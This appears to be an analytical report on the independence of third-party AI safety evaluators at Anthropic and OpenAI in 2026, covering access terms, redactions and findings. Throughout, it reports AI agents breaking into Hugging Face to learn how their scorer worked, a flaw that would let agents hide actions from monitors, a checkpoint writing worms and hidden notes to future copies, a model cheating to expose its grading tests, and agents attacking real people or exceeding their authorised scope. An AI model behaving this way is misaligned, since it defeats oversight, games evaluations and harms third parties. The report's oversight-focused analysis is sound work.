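METR negotiated better publication terms for its pilot of February and March 2026, which assessed the risk that AI agents inside a company would start operating without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' full chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how fast AI was progressing, and how staff used and monitored it. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report covering all four companies.

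The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft as a courtesy a week before it planned to publish, and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

Any company could leave silently at any time before approving the release of its information. If a fifth company had taken part, disliked its private report and left, readers would see the same four names. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers only about redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that it had cut several interesting details supporting its main claims without marking the omissions.

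METR openly said that it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with companies. This influenced both the silent exit and how hard it fought over redactions. In some cases, it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A completely independent evaluator might have left out the same claims, but readers cannot check how METR applied that standard.

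### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher investigate. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* calls this the only external investigation of the incident. The paper says that the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

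The investigators found gaps in the data themselves, and they may not have found all of them. Reuters reported that a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last of their three visits. If the investigation had ended after the two days first planned, their report would have been based on an incomplete record.

The August report described about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the program that scored them worked, rather than to steal the answers.

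To read everything on the board in six days on site, each of the three investigators would have had to get through about 3,900 messages and files a day, which may explain why they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that these agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reported.

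The investigators were not allowed to query the main model, which also weakened their conclusions about motive. Transcripts show what the agents did and what they wrote about their reasons. With access to the model, the investigators could have put it back in a similar situation and changed one thing at a time, such as explaining in advance how the scoring worked, to see whether the agents still attacked. Instead, they had to infer the motive from a single episode.

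OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report and commented on the text. In response, METR and Redwood reorganised and reworded parts of the report, which altered its tone and emphasis, but said they had cut nothing else that mattered to what they concluded. They still endorsed their findings, and spoke well of the access OpenAI had provided in the end. They also said that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. This is direct evidence that an evaluator's hope of future cooperation can affect a report, although it doesn't show that any important finding is missing.

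### A test of OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood had two researchers inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to attack its internal monitoring system. According to the Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and the devices they used never left the building.

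With this access, the researchers found a flaw that agents could have exploited to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get round security restrictions and use all of their users' permissions. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. Keeping most of the report private is reasonable because those pages explain how to evade a monitoring system that was in use, but disclosing that a redaction exists seems unlikely to help an attacker. METR and Redwood said they expected later evaluations to be more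 transparent.

### The negotiations of October 2026

In September, Amodei said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI called for "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Another source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

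The companies were worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to their rivals. One source said the negotiators had discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Both measures would protect secrets, but an employee who watches evaluators learns what they are looking for, and other staff may say less in front of a colleague. A ban on working at two companies would also make it harder for an organisation as small as METR to compare developers.

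Some of a company's most valuable secrets are also evidence about risk. A competitor would be interested in how a company trained its model, for instance, but an evaluator might need to describe that training to explain why the model had learned to deceive. Reuters saw one contract that could prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

Both companies denied that they were trying to control the findings. Anthropic said "significant control" didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models worked and the two sides built a relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, but normally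 redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

These replies are compatible with much of the Reuters report. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI's statement described its position when it replied, which might have been different on 5 October. OpenAI's description of its normal practice also doesn't fit the monitoring test, in which METR and Redwood couldn't disclose redactions on their own authority.

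*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the preferred rules OpenAI published in September included time for developers to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is most useful for a flaw that a company can patch in a few weeks, and less useful when evaluators find that the company habitually ignores warnings.

### Anthropic's three tiers

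On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. The company therefore wants evaluators to study the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. It says evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate.

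Reuters described three tiers of access that Anthropic was developing:

1. Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators can challenge in public.
3. Evaluators have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier.

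METR is in the third tier. Its six staff can use internal systems roughly as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams do, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents or the company's practices. According to Clubic, Anthropic can redact only information in narrow categories that the two organizations agreed on in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so without revealing the redacted information.

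Anthropic doesn't share its models' architecture with METR because METR may also work for other companies, so METR lacks full white-box access as evaluators usually define it. Clubic reports that Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when an assessment needs them. But METR might not know that it needs a detail it has never seen.

SecureBio is in the first tier. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and greater freedom to publish after the current review. A trial period is a reasonable way to test whether an evaluator can keep secrets and do good work. But it also gives SecureBio a reason to be lenient, because Anthropic is deciding whether to expand those permissions while SecureBio writes its report on the company.

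It is less clear what Accenture will be able to see and publish. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) said that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. In October, Anthropic said that all its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, about fourteen times the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August. If those investments go ahead, Accenture will be a long-term business partner as well as an evaluator, so being able to publish without Anthropic's approval will be especially important.

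### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors could receive, depending on the task: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with researchers. The four organisations have separate agreements, and none has unrestricted access to everything on the list.

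Apollo Research's four-month pilot is the longest of those with a stated length. A team of six will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company, and will publish two reports. The team can study unreleased models, training checkpoints, records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and behaviour that the monitors flagged. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property.

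Apollo can talk only to OpenAI employees on an approved list. If another employee approaches it, Apollo has to inform the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an engineer not on the list thinks a manager has hidden a problem, OpenAI would therefore have to be told about the conversation before the engineer could discuss the problem with Apollo. After the October dismissals, some engineers would probably say nothing.

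The rule on attestations limits what Apollo can do with such conversations. Suppose an approved employee tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week during training. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can publish the finding. Otherwise it needs OpenAI to attest to the claim, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how that limits the conclusions.

Attestations have some value, because an employee may be mistaken and it is easier to hold a company to a written statement than to an anonymous remark. They work badly for the most important conversations, where an employee knows something that OpenAI didn't record and would prefer to keep private. Readers would then learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but not whether it was trivial or alarming.

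Transluce will spend six weeks from early December assessing how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. These tests check for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI has to approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

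The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will test at least one. Unaffiliated testers can't supply these results either. Transluce's full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will see the unpublished results. The committee also hears appeals when OpenAI's staff and executives can't settle disputes about access or redactions.

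METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. According to thezvi, METR can sample the relevant checkpoints and read the model's training attempts and the monitoring records. OpenAI limited the assessment to that run, within which METR sets its own priorities. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

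Under its agreement, Goodfire will use its interpretability tools to monitor training runs and help OpenAI debug its models. It will report mainly to OpenAI's own staff but will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count for much as an outside check on the company.

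### Whether deeper access has meant tighter control

Anthropic gives looser publication terms to evaluators with deeper access, even though developers have more to lose from publication when evaluators see more. METR has the most access and can publish without approval, while SecureBio has much less access and needs permission. The reason seems to be that Anthropic trusts evaluators it already knows with both deeper access and more freedom to publish.

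The expected pattern is easier to find at OpenAI, where the restrictions in three cases apply to something outsiders couldn't otherwise have seen. Two researchers saw the code of OpenAI's monitoring system but could publish only a summary. Transluce can test an internal-only model but can't make the results public. Apollo can talk to employees but can't freely report what they say.

METR's experience suggests that what an evaluator can publish depends on more than the depth of its access. It had deep access both to OpenAI's monitoring in July and August and to Anthropic's internal systems from October, but it couldn't disclose OpenAI's redactions and can publicly dispute Anthropic's. The two jobs were different, and a list of security flaws needs more secrecy than most findings, but the developer's willingness and the evaluator's bargaining power probably mattered too. Anthropic's position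 seems to have softened within days in October, when journalists were asking about the talks and both companies had just promised evaluators editorial freedom.

Developers have generally loosened their control over whether a report appears, at least for evaluators with an established reputation. METR once had to submit certain reports for approval, but neither the four-company pilot nor its work at Anthropic required this. Developers have kept much more control over the evidence in a report. A right to redact "non-public information" covers almost everything that an embedded evaluator learns, so a developer that used it fully could leave the conclusions in place and remove most of the reasons for believing them. Anthropic's narrow, pre-agreed redaction categories are an improvement, provided that they stay narrow when a finding is damaging.

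This judgement is based on fewer than ten agreements, and METR was a party to most of them. SecureBio's terms suggest that less well-known evaluators may be getting worse ones.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but many AI safety researchers said in November that OpenAI's programme fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations really seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said these conversations help evaluators find their blind spots. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

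The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed also saw the programme as a retreat. According to thezvi, they argued that its structure makes it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. Mikita Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He wrote that he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation and knew what outsiders had struggled to obtain.

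thezvi welcomed the agreements as useful work by credible organisations, but agreed that they didn't meet Altman's pledge. He pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was a central part of Amodei's original proposal. He also noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. The accord required much less, since it didn't say how outside reviews should work.

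OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that the attestation process gives them a way to use what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, choosing those that mattered most for the safety claims being assessed.

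The critics are right about the pledge, because even Transluce, which has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The lack of standards doesn't explain the gap, since Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier without any standards to follow.

It is less clear how much the gap will harm these assessments. To judge whether OpenAI's tests for deception are good, Transluce mainly needs the tests, the transcripts and the models, and it has a selection of each. METR can learn a lot about one training run without reading staff messages. But an evaluator who wanted to know whether managers had overruled a safety team, or released a model despite a warning, would need to read those messages and talk to staff privately.

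## METR's 2026 assessment inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal records to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR worried that extreme and risky abilities could emerge suddenly if AI made AI research much faster. METR called its access to internal data "unprecedented". But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains at the start that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

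The exact size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. Rodriguez explains that by then Anthropic plans to have better protection against theft of its models and to monitor all the work that goes into developing them. When it published its August risk report, the company thought its models were still short of the threshold.

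### What METR could see

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 27 weeks of one person's work, far more than the three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI had for the Hugging Face investigation. METR's summary of what it received, which thezvi quotes, includes:

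- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- past data on training compute (the computing power used to train models) and on how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms used it
- headcount, and records of which staff were responsible for which advances
- staff surveys, counts of code written, and spending on AI agents
- about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed in advance

METR also had a lot of help. It worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believed knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of speed-up. They met METR often, collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. METR could hardly have made sense of so much unfamiliar data in eleven weeks without them. But it also relied on Anthropic's staff to tell it which data existed and what the data meant.

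Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews avoided particularly sensitive topics. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it couldn't rerun the tests behind the scores. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached a conclusion on this, so nobody outside the company knows whether the answer would have reflected badly on Anthropic.

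METR worked on its usual terms: it was not paid, but it could use the developer's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that this assessment began well before the company's embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post in full. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, but only narrow categories of information from the work of METR's embedded team.

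### The estimate of a doubling

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and depends on ever more computing power.

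The conclusion covers only "well-specified tasks". Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, describe these as tasks that software or a language model can grade, as opposed to messy ones that are harder to define. A model might improve quickly at well-specified tasks but more slowly at deciding which experiment is worth running.

The main published evidence on acceleration is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. An analyst plots each model's score against its date, fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

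That interval understates the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean that Anthropic had barely sped up, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make part of the apparent acceleration an error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which could make comparisons with those companies' models misleading. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

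METR listed other ways it might be wrong. It could be overestimating the acceleration because AECI favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be underestimating it because some growth rates had risen again recently, and because AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

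METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more computing power each year, but the rate of increase hadn't risen. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted.

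If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. That would be slightly below Anthropic's threshold of 2 if the policy counts only the speed-up that AI causes. But METR's uncertainty about both numbers is much larger than that gap, so the calculation can't show whether Anthropic had reached the threshold.

The interviews and surveys are harder to interpret. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI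 to speed up its own development?*

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that staff answered them with little effort. A researcher who works much faster may also still have to wait for a training run to finish. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

AI was mostly assisting researchers, and METR understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Staff described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon. METR saw no convincing evidence that a lack of computing power, data or new ideas would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

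### What the unreleased models added

An outsider could have reached nearly the same figure from scores that Anthropic had already published. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the results Anthropic released for Claude Mythos Preview showed growth of 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.86.

But that estimate depended heavily on Mythos Preview, which scored far above the earlier trend. One exceptional model can make the trend line steeper even if the underlying pace hasn't changed. Later models should have kept improving at nearly 29 points a year if the pace had risen, or at the old rate of about 15 from a higher starting level if Mythos was a one-off jump.

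METR could check this with models the public had never seen. Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR called Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026. To place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones, METR used the date most employees gained access. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of about 1.7, and adding the newer models raised it to 1.9.

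An increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It mattered more that the new models followed the steeper trend, because this made a lasting acceleration, rather than a single jump, more likely than the public models alone had suggested.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score from any developer began rising 90% faster in April 2024, about 18 months before the change METR found at Anthropic. The analysis came before METR's, so it can't confirm or refute an acceleration in 2026. But it makes METR's worry about an unusually slow starting point more plausible. If Anthropic fell behind the rest of the industry in 2024, some of its apparent acceleration could be catching up.

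The closest thing to an outside check came two days after METR published its report. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's graph with different models and trend lines. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fitted the data quite well. Delaying the change by ten weeks, to allow time for Mythos to affect research, gave a multiple of 1.69. dprkay tentatively concluded that METR was right about the current pace, but that the acceleration had been closer to 1.5 for much of 2026. dprkay also thought the pattern might be noise, because the error bars were large.

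These checks used scores Anthropic had supplied. Outsiders could redraw the lines, but they couldn't rerun the tests on the unreleased models, examine the data on training compute or work out how METR arrived at 80%.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed much of the reasoning behind them. The table, which draws mainly on Bot Mutiny's account, compares what METR published on four questions with what readers can't see.

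| Question | What METR published | What readers can't see |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is progress? | About twice as fast, with the AECI results | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How much is due to AI? | Perhaps 80% | Figures for each stage of training |
| What might slow progress down? | No convincing evidence of major bottlenecks within 12 months | Details of the bottlenecks |
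| What happens next? | A significant risk of further acceleration | Forecasts for future models |

METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information, and Anthropic also redacted METR's detailed description of the data it had seen. METR said the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

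The redactions are an especially serious problem because the evidence was ambiguous. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust that METR weighed conflicting evidence well, as well as that it reported the evidence accurately, and METR's own team disagreed about how to weigh it.

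thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true of the evidence as a whole, but at least some of it points the other way. dprkay noticed that METR quotes one Anthropic researcher, identified only as L, as favouring a different explanation. The quotation reads: "My favored interpretation: [redacted non-AI factor]". A reader who wants to know whether AI really caused 80% of the acceleration would want to know what that factor was.

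### McCandlish's defence

According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors. In his post, McCandlish accepted that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic did so because the details were commercially sensitive and because publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

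He also said that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions and that many of them matched his own. He argued that outsiders find it hard to judge how fast AI research is moving because most of it happens inside a few companies, and that the assessment gave them an independent view.

The roadmap argument is convincing for a training method that competitors could copy. It is weaker for a summary figure, such as AI's share of the speed-up at one stage of training, though a rival might still use that to decide where to invest. Anthropic's commercial interests and its safety argument both support the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how many it would have made for safety alone. METR has seen both versions and might be able to judge, but according to Brinsa, it reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

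thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but thought they were worth accepting if METR couldn't have published the report otherwise. He also suggested that Congress should subpoena Anthropic to see the full version, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. This would let people outside the company check METR's reasoning without giving the details to competitors, as long as Congress kept them secret.

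### Whether Anthropic had reached a factor of two

METR's access also let it compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

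METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's evidence on this subject in its review of the February risk report. It thought a staff survey provided little information about the overall risk and recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which give early warning of change. The private August report contained figures for one such indicator, and METR used them to calculate an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

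The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out the company's uncertainty about whether it had crossed the threshold, which is what someone following the policy would most want to know. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its separate review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had crossed it, based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy.

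Only someone who had read both versions could have found this discrepancy. METR was able to publish enough about it for readers to compare the wording, which it could not do for the assessment of the causes.

Anthropic soon changed its position. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in one version of its prospectus, the document that describes a company's business and risks to investors, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a new version on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic wrote that it had determined that the threshold was met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it didn't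 consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. It's unclear whether METR's findings influenced the decision. The November determination doesn't prove that the August wording was wrong, since the determination was about a point further in the future.

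McCandlish had promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed-up, its standing under the policy, and new safety and security measures. The prospectus gave Anthropic's standing. An analysis of the speed-up would be most useful to outsiders if it included some of the figures that Anthropic had redacted from METR's report. METR could then say whether the published figures fairly represented everything it had seen.

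On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. It accepts, though, that Anthropic probably did delay something, because the company had told investors about a delay in October and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's embedded team might be able to confirm the dates from internal records, but would find it much harder to judge whether a project is really safety research.

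## Whether unflattering findings show that the independence worry is overstated

In its November 2026 report, METR wrote that Anthropic had publicly understated how much its research was speeding up. An evaluator that cared only about keeping its access would probably have left that out. Other evaluators that depend on developers have also produced unflattering findings, and none is known to have lost access as a result. If evaluators can criticise a developer and still be invited back, developers may have less power over findings than people who put independence first believe.

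### Five critical findings

In 2025, Anthropic contracted with Apollo Research to test an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Anthropic reported in the model's system card that Apollo had found more strategic deception in the checkpoint than in any other frontier model it had studied. The checkpoint tried to write self-spreading computer worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but it still advised Anthropic not to deploy the model "either internally or externally".

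Anthropic replied in the same document that Apollo's findings largely matched its own, but that most of the behaviour came from the checkpoint's severe tendency to obey harmful instructions, which Anthropic hadn't yet fixed. It also pointed out that Apollo had told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost" in most of its tests. Anthropic believed that the final version behaved about as well as other models in use, but it had no results from Apollo's tests on that version. Fortune (2025) reported Apollo's advice, but also credited Anthropic with publishing a full safety report when Google and OpenAI had faced criticism for delaying or omitting theirs.

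METR made its harshest judgement of an Anthropic risk report in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It doubted the staff survey that Anthropic relied on, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the report. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, led it to agree that the risk was very low.

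In June 2026, METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model. It had caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person if the model succeeds at it half the time. The answer depended on how METR treated the cheating:

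| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR (2026) didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, so OpenAI launched the model without a usable score on a well-known measure of progress. But OpenAI had acknowledged in its system card that the model sometimes cheated and fabricated research results, according to R&D World, so METR's finding wasn't much of a surprise. OpenAI still planned a general release "in the coming weeks", according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), which came out on the same day as METR's report.

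The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published two critical findings of its own. In August, it disclosed that AI agents had attacked real people and organisations during one of its hacking tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

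AISI then ran a simulation to test whether OpenAI's next model would do something similar. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, an attack on software that other programs rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on other targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope.

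The table summarises who published each finding and what happened afterwards.

| Finding | Who published it | Visible cost to the developer | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's advice on Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic | Bad headlines, along with credit for openness | Apollo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year |
| METR's review of Anthropic's report, May 2026 | METR | A public correction and a revised report | METR worked with Anthropic on Opus 5.5 in September and joined it as an embedded evaluator in October |
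| METR on cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR, with OpenAI's approval | No usable time-horizon score | METR investigated the Hugging Face incident in August |
| AISI on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | AISI | Evidence that the models had targeted real people | AISI said it was investigating further with both companies |
| AISI on GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AISI | Doubt about a claim OpenAI had used to sell the model | AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release |

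The evidence of continued access is weakest for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic. AISI published a further analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour in October, but it could have based this on transcripts it already had.

### Why the record is encouraging

AISI has contradicted what OpenAI told its customers, which it would be unlikely to do if the hope of future access badly distorted evaluators' findings. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra the company's most aligned model. It said that in one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra never had. Twenty-five days later, AISI reported that Astra went out of bounds more often than Sol. OpenAI and AISI used different tests, so both results may be correct, and AISI warned that the models may have behaved differently because they spotted signs of a simulation. But anyone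 who had read only OpenAI's post would have thought that Sol was more likely than Astra to exceed its instructions.

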